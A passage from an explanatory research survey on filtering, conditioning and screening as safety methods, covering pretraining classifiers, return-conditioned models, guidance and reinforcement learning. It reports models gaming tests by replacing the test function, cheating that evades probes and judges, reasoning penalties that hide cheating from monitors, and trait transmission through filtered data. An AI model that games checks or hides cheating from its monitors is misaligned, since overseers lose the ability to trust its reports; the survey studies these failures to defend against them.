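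The questions were independent of the blocklist, but the researchers had generated the added documents to match the article questions, so the drop from 45% to 9% may partly reflect models that had learned the answers. The textbook questions are a better test because no documents corresponded to them, and the drop there was just as large. In both sets, the model only picks between two written options, which is very different from observing what it does.

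A high score before further training could also mislead. When the researchers added the good examples only in a short final stage of pretraining, misaligned choices fell to 0.9%, but rose back to 15% after further training. Adding good examples also lowered the average score across seven capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. The researchers had the budget for only one run per version.

### A judge's score as a reward

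In all these experiments, the score or blocklist was applied before training on the documents began. Tan and colleagues instead used a judge's scores as a reward during pretraining. A separate judge gave their best model a safety score of 91.1. Continued pretraining on SlimPajama, a more heavily filtered corpus, left the score at about 77, where it had started. On prompts from ToxiGen, the collection of hateful text without slurs, the safety score rose from 80 to 93, so the reward does not seem to have taught the model to replace open insults with veiled ones.

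Most of the safety gain may not require a reward. When Tan and colleagues pretrained models from scratch, ordinary training gave a safety score of 85.2, and imitating rewritten text without a judge gave 96.7. Letting a judge choose whether the model should imitate a rewritten passage or its own continuation gave 97.5, though it improved the general quality of the text much more.

Their experiments on quality and factual accuracy are harder to interpret, because the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, supplied the reward and evaluated most of the results. When GPT-OSS compared each trained model with the starting model, it preferred the one trained on a smaller judge's rewards 72% of the time and the one trained on its own rewards 84% of the time. The extra 12 points could mean that GPT-OSS provides better rewards, or that the second model learned to produce whatever GPT-OSS scores highly. The second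 model also did better on standard tests that need no judge, averaging 51.1, compared with 49.6 for the first and 47.6 for the starting model, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

A separate judge gives less protection than one might expect. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school maths problems, using the models' own verdicts on their answers as the reward. The share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges from two other families, Llama and Gemma, also accepted these errors, and a panel that required all three families to agree still accepted 55% of them. Zhou had suppressed the models' written reasoning, and the problem might be milder with it.

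Neither these judges nor Tan and colleagues' safety judge had a correct answer to compare with, so agreement from a second safety judge is weaker evidence than a human check would be. Tan and colleagues' factuality judge is probably less affected by this problem, because it compared each continuation with the original document.

Zhou's models learned to write wrong answers that a judge would accept. A filter also passes on errors that its classifier accepts, but only as often as people happened to write them.

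### Writers who adapt to the filter

That rate can change if the people who write or publish the documents know about the filter and benefit from passing it. They can then maximize the score themselves, even though the developer only uses it to select documents.

In the example at the start of this section, the filter removed 12,000 openly abusive documents. Suppose the people who wrote 4,000 of them learn how the classifier works and rewrite their abuse as veiled insults that pass. The developer collects the documents again and applies the same filter. Veiled insults now make up 0.82% of the kept documents instead of 0.40%, and the classifier's overall miss rate has risen from 34% to 54%, although the average safety score of the raw corpus has improved. The filter still preserves the mix of documents at each score, but the corpus it draws from is worse. Any guarantee that limits how much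 selection can add to the harm is now relative to that worse corpus.

Writers of financial reports have measurably adapted to a text classifier. Investors increasingly use software to read companies' reports. Automated downloads of annual and quarterly filings in the United States rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published lists of words that signal negative or uncertain tone in such documents. Oxford Law Blogs (2020) explains that the frequency of these words had predicted companies' legal liability and the market's reaction.

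*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that companies that could expect more machine readers cut back on the listed words after 2011. The working-paper version compares these words, which algorithms penalized, with words that count as negative only in dictionaries meant for human readers. Companies avoided the listed words more, which suggests that they were writing for the software and did not simply have better news. Cao and colleagues found further evidence of this after the 2018 release of BERT, a language model that others could use to judge tone. The effect was stronger among companies with more to gain.

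The study shows that writers changed the measured tone, but it doesn't establish how much worse the word lists became at predicting trouble. Companies also have professional writers and unusually strong incentives to manage their tone, while most people who post on the web have no reason to care whether a language model trains on their text. Comparable measurements for pretraining filters are hard to find.

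Text adapted to the score could still reach a corpus indirectly. Forum users who veil an insult to get it past a moderation service such as Perspective also unintentionally get it past a pretraining filter that uses the same classifier. Advertisers and propagandists might target the filter on purpose. Text from models that other developers trained to maximize the same score would have a similar effect.

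Developers could check whether writers have adapted to the classifier with a comparison like Cao and colleagues'. They would have people read samples of high-scoring text from before and after the classifier became public, then compare the share of harmful documents at each score. If that share rose faster on sites that use the classifier for moderation than on other sites, writers probably adapted to it, and the developers would need to measure the filter's miss rate again on recent text.

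## What happens when a control token asks for more than the data contain?

The 2023 pretraining experiments used only two labels, "good" and "bad", and the corpus contained plenty of text with each. If the label is a number, a developer can ask for a higher score than any document has. Most of the evidence about such requests comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers use them to control game-playing programs and robots.

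### The Decision Transformer

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a GPT-style network on recordings of games and simulated robots. Each recording is a sequence of situations, actions and rewards, and the sum of its rewards is its *return*. Before each situation, the researchers inserted the return the player collected from that point on. The network learned by ordinary imitation to predict the player's next action.

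A developer gives the model a desired return and the current situation, and the model picks an action. If the developer requests 10 points and the action earns 3, the next request is for 7.

In one test, an agent had to pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third. The training data were 10,000 episodes of random actions, which succeed 3.1% of the time. When asked for success, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time. Imitating only the successful episodes gave 95.1%, so the request had much the same effect as filtering the data. When data were scarce, the request did better than a filter, which discards the poor episodes that a model conditioned on a score can still learn from. On the Atari game Breakout, with 1% of a large dataset, the Decision Transformer scored 268 on a scale where a professional player scores 100, while imitating only the best tenth of the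 data scored 29.

Many methods that learn from fixed recordings estimate each action's value and choose the actions with the highest estimates. Choosing this way exploits errors in the estimates, so these methods need safeguards such as deliberately pessimistic estimates. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the Decision Transformer does well without such safeguards because it does not maximize a learned estimate.

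### Requests inside and beyond the data

Let P(a | s) be the share of recorded players who took action a in situation s. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data and a perfect fit, a request for return R produces action a with probability

Q(a | s, R) = P(a | s) · P(R | s, a) / P(R | s).

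This is Bayes' rule, and it works for any return that some players achieved from that situation. If no player achieved R, the formula gives zero divided by zero. The model's behaviour then depends on how the network generalizes from lower requests. It might repeat its behaviour for the highest return it has seen, continue a trend, or do something no player ever did.

Chen and colleagues varied the requested return over a wide range. On Pong and two simulated robots, the return obtained matched the request almost perfectly. On some games, such as Seaquest, the model could sometimes extrapolate to requests above the best return in the data. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) notes that users now generally set the first request above the theoretical maximum. They want the best behaviour the model can produce and don't expect to obtain the return they request.

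In these games the return is the target, so a model that extrapolates to a higher return has played better. A higher safety score doesn't guarantee safer text. Suppose the sentences in a corpus have safety scores up to 0.99, and the highest-scoring sentences are more formal and mention people less. A model conditioned on a score of 1.00 might continue that trend and write text blander than anything in the corpus. The classifier might give that text a high score, but the training data don't show whether it would be safer.

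### The luck problem

Even a request inside the range of the data can go wrong. Suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 5, so it loses 3.5 on average. A safe act always pays 3. In the data, half the players gambled and half chose the safe act.

| Request | Average return in the matching recordings | How often the model gambles | Average return the model gets |
|---|---|---|---|
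| None (plain imitation) | −0.25 | 50% | −0.25 |
| At least 3 | 3.6 | 9% | 2.4 |
| Exactly 3 | 3 | 0% | 3 |
| Exactly 10 | 10 | 100% | −3.5 |

Everyone who won 10 had gambled, so a model asked for 10 always gambles. It does worse than a model that imitates everyone. More data would not help, because the results in the table are already for a model that fits the data perfectly.

This is consistent with the earlier proof that selection by score preserves the mix of good and bad at each score. That proof covers complete outputs, which here include both the action and the roll of the dice. A filter selects the two together, whereas the model reproduces only the action, and the dice are rolled again.

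Luck matters when the score depends on what happens after the model has written its text. If users rated financial advice a year later, the top ratings might go to advice to buy a single stock that happened to soar. A model asked for top-rated advice would then recommend single stocks. A model trained on a toxicity classifier's labels doesn't have this problem, because the classifier gives the same text the same score every time.

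### When a request can be trusted

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a model will come close to the requested return under three conditions:

- From every starting situation, at least a fraction α of the recordings achieve the requested return.
- The environment is nearly deterministic, so each action has its usual result except with probability at most ε.
- The request falls by exactly the reward received after each step.

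If an episode has H steps and each step pays between 0 and 1, the average return falls short of the request by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

In a deterministic environment ε is zero, so the model achieves the return the developer requests, including the best possible return if it appears in the data. But the guarantee weakens quickly. With 10 steps, a 1% chance of a surprise at each step and a requested return that 10% of recordings achieve, the bound is 12, which is useless because the maximum return over 10 steps is 10.

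In one of their examples, no request leads to good behaviour. With ε set to 1%, one action succeeds 99% of the time, but only 1% of players chose it. The other succeeds 1% of the time, and 99% of players chose it. Each action therefore produced half of the recorded successes, so a model asked for success picks the good action only half the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, compared with about 2% for the players.

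Even in a deterministic task, return conditioning can fail if high returns are rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task in which the model learns to make the better first move only when asked for a return that about one in 10^(H/2) recordings achieves, where H is the number of steps. With 20 steps, that is one in 10 billion. Methods that evaluate individual steps can avoid this problem by combining the good parts of different recordings, which return-conditioned models cannot do in general.

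Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) prove in *You Can't Count on Luck* that a model can reliably fulfil a request only if knowing that past players fulfilled it gives no further information about how the environment responded to their actions. A return of 10 fails this test because it shows that the gamble paid off. Their remedy, ESPER, groups the recordings by what the players did, not by how lucky they were. One network assigns the groups, and a second uses them to predict the environment's next response. Training penalizes the first network whenever its groups improve those predictions. ESPER then replaces each recording's return with its group's average. In the gambling example, every gamble is labelled −3.5 and every safe act is labelled 3, so a request for the highest label leads to the safe act.

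On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER won 81% of games and the Decision Transformer won 57%. Increasing the data from 250,000 to 5 million steps did not help the return-conditioned model. ESPER also did better at Connect Four against an opponent who sometimes made random mistakes, although the paper's Connect Four scores for the Decision Transformer are inconsistent.

ESPER removes luck from a score but not bias. If a classifier consistently overrates veiled insults, averaging its scores over many of them leaves the error unchanged.

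### Guidance in diffusion models

A model with only two labels can also go beyond its data if a developer amplifies the label's effect. The technique comes from diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, the network estimates the gradient of ln p(x), which is the direction of change that would make the image more probable.

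*Classifier guidance* steers such a model towards pictures of, say, a dog by adding a second gradient at every step: the change that most increases an image classifier's confidence that the picture shows a dog. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, point out that this resembles an adversarial attack, which follows the same kind of gradient to fool a classifier. Classifier guidance had improved image-quality scores, but those scores also came from image classifiers, so the images might only have been fooling those classifiers.

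Their alternative, *classifier-free guidance*, needs no classifier during generation. They trained one network on labelled images and removed the label at random from some of them, usually 10% or 20%, so the network learned to generate images both with and without a label. During generation, each step follows

∇ln p(x) + w · [∇ln p(x | label) − ∇ln p(x)],

where w is the guidance weight. (Ho and Salimans number the weights so that theirs are one lower.) By Bayes' rule, the part in brackets equals ∇ln p(label | x), so the result is roughly a sample from

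p_w(x) ∝ p(x) · p(label | x)^w.

A weight of 0 ignores the label and a weight of 1 is ordinary conditioning. Above 1, the model also moves away from what it would generate without a label. Image generators including DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion adopted the method, according to the survey *Generative Models* (2026).

Suppose a corpus has three kinds of text, and human readers label them "good" 2%, 30% and 90% of the time.

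| Guidance weight | Text labelled good 2% of the time | 30% of the time | 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the corpus) | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 (conditioning) | 37% | 61% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 78% | 21% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

About 4.9% of the corpus has the "good" label, so conditioning can't make any kind of text more than 21 times as common. At a guidance weight of 3, the rarest kind is 214 times as common as in the corpus, so Taylor's bound for selecting 4.9% of the text no longer holds. The formula also gives the optimum of a penalized reward, with ln p(label | x) as the reward and a penalty of 1/w per nat. Sampling with a large guidance weight can therefore optimize as hard as maximizing a weakly penalized reward, even though training involved only imitation.

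Stronger guidance can also help. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example with the rarely chosen good action, a guidance weight of 2 would raise the chance of choosing that action from 50% to 99%. Stronger guidance would make no difference to a model conditioned on winning 10 in the gambling example, because the safe act never pays 10.

Ho and Salimans measured how the weight affects images of 128 by 128 pixels. The Inception score is higher when a classifier recognizes the images easily. FID compares generated images with real ones, and lower is better.

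| Guidance weight | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 7.3 |
| 1.3 | 158 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 298 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 421 | 21.5 |

The Inception score kept improving while FID improved and then got much worse, much as the proxy and gold scores did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. FID isn't a gold score, though, because it also relies on an image classifier, and part of its worsening reflects lost variety. The strongly guided images also had oversaturated colours. Because the method used no classifier gradients, Ho and Salimans concluded that a high Inception score doesn't require an adversarial attack on a classifier.

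### Does guidance put pressure on a safety score?

The same method works for text. For each possible next token, a program would start with the log-probability without the "good" label and add w times the change the label makes. At w = 3, a phrase twice as common in "good" text as in the whole corpus would get 8 times its usual weight, before rescaling.

In theory, guidance need not put adversarial pressure on the classifier that supplied the labels. If the label depends only on the classifier's score, guidance preserves the mix of texts at each score, as a filter does. If "good" means a score above a threshold, p(good | x) is 0 or 1, and raising it to a power changes nothing.

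But a real network only estimates how typical a text is of the label. Suppose a kind remark and a veiled insult have the same safety score, but the network rates the insult as 10% more typical of "good" text. Ordinary conditioning raises the insult's frequency relative to the remark by 10%. A weight of 5 raises it by 61%, and a weight of 20 multiplies it by 6.7. Amplifying this small imitation error creates adversarial pressure, as defined here.

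*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a toy calculation to show that limiting the strength of conditioning protects against some proxy errors but not others. Conditioning could shift probabilities along only one feature, up to a fixed strength, and the calculation used whichever allowed strength gave the highest proxy reward. When the proxy overrated rare, low-quality outputs, conditioning gave a true reward of 0.60, while unrestricted optimization reached 0.67 and then fell to 0.40. But when the proxy's largest error was on an output that was already common, conditioning gave a proxy reward of 0.87 and a true reward of only 0.04.

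### Guidance as policy improvement

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses guidance to get better behaviour than the data contain. It labels each action by its *advantage*, which is how much more return the action brings on average than the recorded player's usual behaviour in the same situation. Because advantage is an average, an accurate estimate also removes the effect of luck. In the gambling example, the gamble has a negative advantage even when it pays 10.

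They prove that if a model multiplies each action's probability by a factor that never falls as advantage rises, the average return cannot fall. Raising the factor to a power w keeps this property, so developers can adjust the strength of the improvement after training. The theorem assumes exact advantages and exact sampling. If the advantages come from a flawed proxy, the theorem guarantees only that the average proxy score won't fall.

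In simulated tasks where a robot had to reach a goal, Frans and colleagues used the goal as the label. Raising the weight from 1 to 3 increased success from 4% to 30% in a giant maze and from 13% to 37% in moving a cube using camera images. A few tasks showed no benefit, and performance sometimes fell beyond a certain weight. They think this was probably because the actions moved too far from the data.

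In other experiments, they labelled actions only as having positive or negative advantage. In theory, the weight should then make no difference, but they found that changing it could still improve performance. These gains must come from the network's imperfect fit to the labels, which suggests that a theory of ideal conditioning may also fail to predict the effects of strong guidance with a safety label.

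In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence applied the idea to real robots. They first trained a network to predict how many steps a robot still needed to finish its task. They used these predictions to estimate each action's advantage, then put the text "Advantage: positive" before actions whose advantage was above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" before the rest. Corrections by human operators always got the positive label. They trained the robot model on all the data, including its own earlier attempts, and requested "positive" when they ran it.

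The method more than doubled tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate for folding varied laundry and making espresso. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. With the same robot data, the method also outperformed a version of PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Gao and colleagues used. These results measure finished tasks rather than predicted advantages, so requesting a high proxy score improved the target here.

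Amin and colleagues normally used a guidance weight of 1. They warn that high weights can push actions to the extremes of what the data contain and make the robot behave aggressively. They got good results more easily by adjusting the threshold for a positive label. They also restarted from the original pretrained model in every round, because this helped prevent drift. But they added the robot's own attempts to the next round's data, so the data changed between rounds, unlike the fixed data in the 2023 pretraining experiments.

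### A proposed gold-score test

None of these experiments asked a language model for increasingly high scores on a flawed proxy and then checked its outputs with a better measure. In a 2022 footnote, Gao and colleagues suggested doing this by requesting a series of proxy scores from a model like the Decision Transformer, measuring the gold score at each, and plotting the two as they had for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. A brief search found no published run of this test on a language model.

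For a safety classifier, developers could label each training text with its proxy score and then request scores from the middle of the training range to well beyond its maximum. They would need to record each sample's proxy score as well as its gold score, because a model might not produce the extreme scores requested. Within the training range, the theory predicts that samples with a given proxy score should be as good, on average, as corpus texts with that score. If they were worse, imitation itself would have put pressure on the proxy.

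There is no such prediction for requests beyond the range of the data. The proxy and gold scores might both level off, making those requests harmless but useless. If both scores rose, the model would have extrapolated something real about safety. If the proxy score rose while the gold score fell, the control token would have caused over-optimization without any reward signal.

A similar test with guidance might not require new training. Korbak and colleagues left about 1% of sentences unlabelled, so their released conditional models can write with or without the "good" label. Researchers could raise the guidance weight on the toxicity model and have people check the samples for veiled insults. Ho and Salimans removed the label at least ten times as often, so the unlabelled predictions of these models might be poor. A bad result could therefore come from too little unlabelled training instead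 of a flaw in Detoxify.

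## What happens when a model's own outputs are filtered instead of penalized?

Unlike documents that people have already written, a model's own outputs can change in response to a filter, because each update affects the outputs that are filtered next. During reinforcement learning, developers with a detector for bad outputs can either subtract a *penalty* from the reward of each flagged output or remove flagged outputs from the update, which is called *screening*. MacDermott's argument for selection suggests that screening should be safer.

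### The same detectors as penalty and as filter

*Steering RL Training* (2025) compares the two uses directly. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 992 programming problems. A solution that passed the tests earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned half a point. The model could exploit a loophole in the environment by replacing the function that tested its code with one of its own. An answer counted as cheating if it passed only the model's own tests.

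Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. When trained without a detector, it learned to cheat in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps, and eventually cheated 79% of the time on new problems. In another 14% of cases, it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

The researchers tried four kinds of detector:

- a perfect check, which ran the real tests
- the same check with some of its verdicts flipped at random, so that it was 90% or 70% accurate
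- a probe, trained on the starting model's activations
- a judge, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which read each answer

The penalty was 3 points, so a detected cheat earned no more than a wrong answer. Each combination of detector and method had three runs.

| Detector | Accuracy in training | Result with penalty | Result with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect check | 100% | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
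| Check with flipped verdicts | 90% or 70% | 15% cheating on average at 90% accuracy, after one run of three took it up | More cheating than with the penalty |
| Probe | About 80% | 0% cheating | One run of three took up cheating |
| Judge | About 50% | No run above 20% cheating | Two runs of three took up cheating |

The cheating rate ended above 20% in one of the 15 penalty runs and four of the 15 screening runs. This is weak evidence that penalties prevent cheating better, since two equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

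Screening preserved coding ability better than penalties did, measured on problems without the loophole. With the perfect check, both methods beat a model trained in an environment that had no loophole. Less accurate detectors reduced coding performance under both methods, but at equal detector accuracy the screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than the penalized ones (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3), a sizeable difference for a model that solved only about 12% of the test problems before training. When a detector wrongly flags a sample, screening only discards it, while a penalty teaches the model to avoid something harmless.

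Preventing cheating may matter beyond coding, because MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can become misaligned more broadly. According to *Steering RL Training*, they also found that penalties based on a perfect detector reduced this effect in a large model.

### Why screening with a perfect detector still let cheating grow

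The 0.9% in the first row is surprising, because the perfect check removed every cheat from every update. However, the model kept replacing the tests, and did so more often as training went on. When it replaced the tests but also wrote a correct solution, the answer didn't count as cheating and stayed in the update.

A simple example shows how screening could encourage this. Suppose the model replaces the tests in 20 of 100 answers and solves a fifth of the problems either way. Of those 20 answers, 4 are correct and 16 are cheats. Of the other 80, 16 are correct and 64 are wrong.

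| Method | Average reward when the model replaces the tests | Average reward when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Penalty | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Screening | 3.5 (on the 4 answers that remain) | 1.1 |

Replacing the tests brings no advantage under a penalty. Screening removes all the answers that would have counted against this habit, and in the answers that remain, it appears to lead reliably to a correct solution. The update therefore encourages the habit, which produces a cheat when the model can't solve the problem. This is only one possible explanation. Testing it would require measuring what made the habit more common, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for such measurements.

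The example also shows how screening differs from conditioning. A model that only imitated the remaining answers would learn to replace the tests in 4 of every 84 answers, down from 20 in 100. The screened model instead maximizes its reward on those answers. A cheat that the detector misses earns the full 3.5 points, and the cheats it catches don't count against the strategy.

With a penalty, the cheats that are caught count toward the average reward for cheating. If the detector catches a fraction c of cheats, cheating earns 3.5 − 3c points on average. At 90% that is 0.8 points, which is less than the 1.1 points for an ordinary attempt but more than the 0.5 for a wrong answer. Most of the model's attempts at these problems are wrong, so cheating can still be the better option on a hard problem, and it became the dominant behavior in one run with the 90% detector. The researchers calculate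 that a penalty of 4 points would have reduced the average to −0.1, although each false alarm would also have taken away more points.

Screening can also fail if the detector flags too much. In one run, screening with the probe removed more than half of the samples. Correct answers were already rare, so the few cheats that got through dominated the update.

Undetected cheating may have grown during training. In runs where cheating took hold, the accuracy of the probe or judge fell by about 16 points from the start of training to the end, while in the other runs it changed little. With these two detectors, cheating seems to have taken hold only when they were used as filters, so the decline probably happened under filtering. The researchers considered the number of runs too small for a firm conclusion.

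### A larger follow-up

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) repeated the coding experiment with ten runs per setting, twice as many training steps and new detectors. This time, penalties from a probe or a judge failed to stop cheating in most runs. One likely reason is that the new probe was trained on other kinds of data, as a developer's probe would be if nobody knew in advance what the cheating would look like.

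Simulated detectors that made random errors and were 70% or 90% accurate matched or outperformed real detectors that had been at least as accurate before training. A model can exploit only errors that follow a pattern, so here too a detector's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work once training began.

Wong and colleagues distinguish two ways a probe can stop working. The model may come to favour cheats that the probe would have missed from the beginning, or training may change the model's activations so that the probe scores the same text lower. Under penalties, the model first exploited the probe's existing errors, and its activations changed only after cheating had become common. Screening completely prevented the change in activations, but the model still learned to cheat by exploiting the existing errors. Screening brought no benefit with judges.

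This fits the theory fairly well. Under screening, no answer earns more for having a lower probe score, so the model has little incentive to change how the probe scores its answers. But cheats that the probe misses still earn the reward for passing the tests, so that reward creates adversarial pressure by making them more common among answers that pass the filter.

Stronger penalties stopped more of the cheating but carried other risks. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of the reward for correctness, 40% of runs ended up producing almost only incorrect answers. Penalties with a low weight, or from a detector that rarely fired, did not reduce cheating. Without a detector, all runs on the usual problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% on an easier set, presumably because a model that can earn the reward honestly has less to gain from the loophole.

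A detector held out of training as a final check may also be less independent than developers hope. In three runs with penalties from one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

The comparison between screening and penalties gave mixed results in the other two environments. One rewarded a medical chatbot partly for agreeing with patients' mistaken guesses. Screening with a more sensitive probe and using easier questions lowered the rate of such agreement by 22.4 percentage points and lowered performance by 1.2 points. The other environment rewarded detailed biographies, and the model learned to invent facts. The same combination lowered the rate of invention by only 9 points, and penalties would have worked slightly better than screening. A stronger and more sensitive judge, used as a penalty, lowered that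 rate by 86.2 points.

Other factors can matter as much as whether outputs are penalized or filtered. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that a model's honesty after training with a lie detector depended on the detector's quality, how close training kept the model to the original, and whether training was on-policy or off-policy.

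### Google's accidental penalty

Google accidentally applied a penalty of this kind to a model's written reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of cheats the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

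In a comparable run where the training signal did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty, rather than training in general, caused the drop.

Suppose the model initially cheated on 100 of 1,000 problems, cheating grew in line with the features of the solutions, and honest answers never mention cheating.

| | Start of training | End of training |
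|---|---|---|
| Cheats mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Cheats not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Honest answers | 900 | 874 |
| Share of cheats among answers that don't mention cheating | 1.2% | 5.0% |

On these assumptions, reasoning that looks clean is about four times as likely as before to hide a cheat. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement even though cheating increased.

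If Google had instead discarded the answers that mentioned cheating and trained a fresh copy of the model to imitate the rest, answers that cheated without mentioning it would have made up 11 of the 911 examples, or 1.2%. They were 1.1% of all answers before filtering, so one round would have changed little, although the effect can compound over repeated rounds.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that adding a monitor of a model's written reasoning to the reward can produce more capable and better aligned agents if the optimization is light. Google still doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning, and it gives its own accident as an example of why.

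### Cheating learned from examples without cheating

If penalties can hide a problem, one alternative is to filter a model's outputs and train only on the good ones. In 2025, researchers tested whether a model could learn to cheat from such data even if the filter made no mistakes.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing code that handled the wrong one as a special case, which counted as cheating. With a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) that encouraged this, the model cheated 28% of the time. The researchers then drew ten answers per problem and kept only those the judge had labeled honest. They checked the data by hand and removed two or three cheats the judge had missed, which left 146 examples.

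Fine-tuning the model on these examples with the system prompt still in place reduced cheating, as expected. Removing the prompt from the examples before fine-tuning significantly increased cheating on new problems of the same kind, even though no example contained a cheat. The increase was almost as large as the one from training only on cheats with the prompt in place. That comparison may overstate the relative effect of the filtered data, because a model trained with the prompt can learn to cheat only when prompted to.

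The researchers think the reasoning in the examples is the cause. The filter checked only the final code, not the reasoning. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that one was wrong. Training on these examples without the system prompt taught the model to think about passing tests when nobody had asked it to.

Among other models, the same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot. In every model, however, removing the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it.

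One mechanism could produce both results. Suppose a model cheats on 40% of problems when its reasoning mentions passing the tests and on 5% when it doesn't. Half of the filtered examples mention passing the tests. After training on them, the model mentions it equally often, but cheats in only 30% of those cases because so many of the examples end without cheating.

| | Thinks about the tests, before | Cheats, before | Cheats, after |
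|---|---|---|---|
| Model that rarely thinks about the tests | 10% | 8.5% | 17.5% |
| Model that often does | 80% | 33% | 17.5% |

The training pulls both models towards the same behaviour, which is worse for one and better for the other.

Some readers found the result unsurprising, because training a model without a prompt on outputs it wrote with that prompt is a known way to make the prompt's effect permanent. It is more surprising that the effect outweighed 146 honest answers. The researchers also did not run an important test of the explanation, which is to train a model on the code alone, without the reasoning. If cheating still rose, something less visible than the reasoning would have to be responsible.

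Taylor's bound still holds here, but it only limits how much more common a behavior can become than it was in the distribution being filtered. In this experiment, that distribution came from a model told to cheat if necessary, so reasoning about how to pass tests could stay within the bound and still be far more common than in the model without that instruction.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's trait from data unrelated to that trait, which they call *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the procedure. The researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt saying, for instance, that it loves cats, and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers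 fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining outputs, then ask it 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is. Some students name the teacher's animal far more often than they did before fine-tuning.

The filter makes no errors here by its own standard, since every example is just a list of numbers. The information is in small differences in how often the teacher and the student write particular digits. Suppose that, in some context, the teacher writes a 7 in 11% of positions and the student would in 10%. A single example with nine digits provides about 0.005 nats of evidence about which model wrote it, which changes the odds by half a percent. Ten thousand such examples provide about 49 nats, or odds of roughly 10²¹ to one. Training on all the examples can therefore pick up a difference that no check of individual examples could find.

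A filter that checks only the format removes none of this evidence, because it leaves the relative frequencies of valid lists unchanged. This is also why filtering doesn't put adversarial pressure on a score. The hidden signal passes through without either model searching for a weakness in the filter, because the teacher's trait affects everything it writes, including text that passes the filter.

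### How numbers can carry a preference

A short calculation shows why it helps if the teacher and student start from the same weights. Let the student's weights be θ and the teacher's θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that gives the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in the model's outputs on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student reduces the squared difference by gradient descent, its first step points in the direction JᵀJΔ. The part of that step along Δ is proportional to

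ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

So the student's weights move towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, whatever the prompts are about. If the trait has any effect on how the model continues lists of numbers, copying the lists moves the student's weights towards the change that produced the trait. If the student and teacher had different starting weights, Δ would not be small, and the argument would fail. The argument also assumes that the student copies the teacher's exact probabilities rather than a finite sample of its outputs, and that the trait comes from a change in weights rather than a prompt.

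Researchers have proposed several more specific mechanisms for subliminal learning. Raising the probability of one token may unavoidably raise the probability of an unrelated one, so that a number and an animal become linked. Another group found that the signal is in the few tokens where the teacher and student would predict differently, and that leaving these tokens out of training eliminates the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a *steering vector*, which produces the trait when added to a model's activations. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, support a link of this kind. They produced subliminal data by adding a steering vector to the teacher, and the gradients from training on those data correlated with the vector. They suggest that this correlation could help developers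 audit data, since ordinary inspection would miss the signal.

### A fragile effect

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning depends heavily on the details of fine-tuning. They used *LoRA*, a method that saves compute by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The size of the addition is its *rank*. The teacher, which had a preference for wolves, and the student were both versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

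| LoRA rank | Student's answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| Before training | 8.9% |
| 4 | 9.1% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
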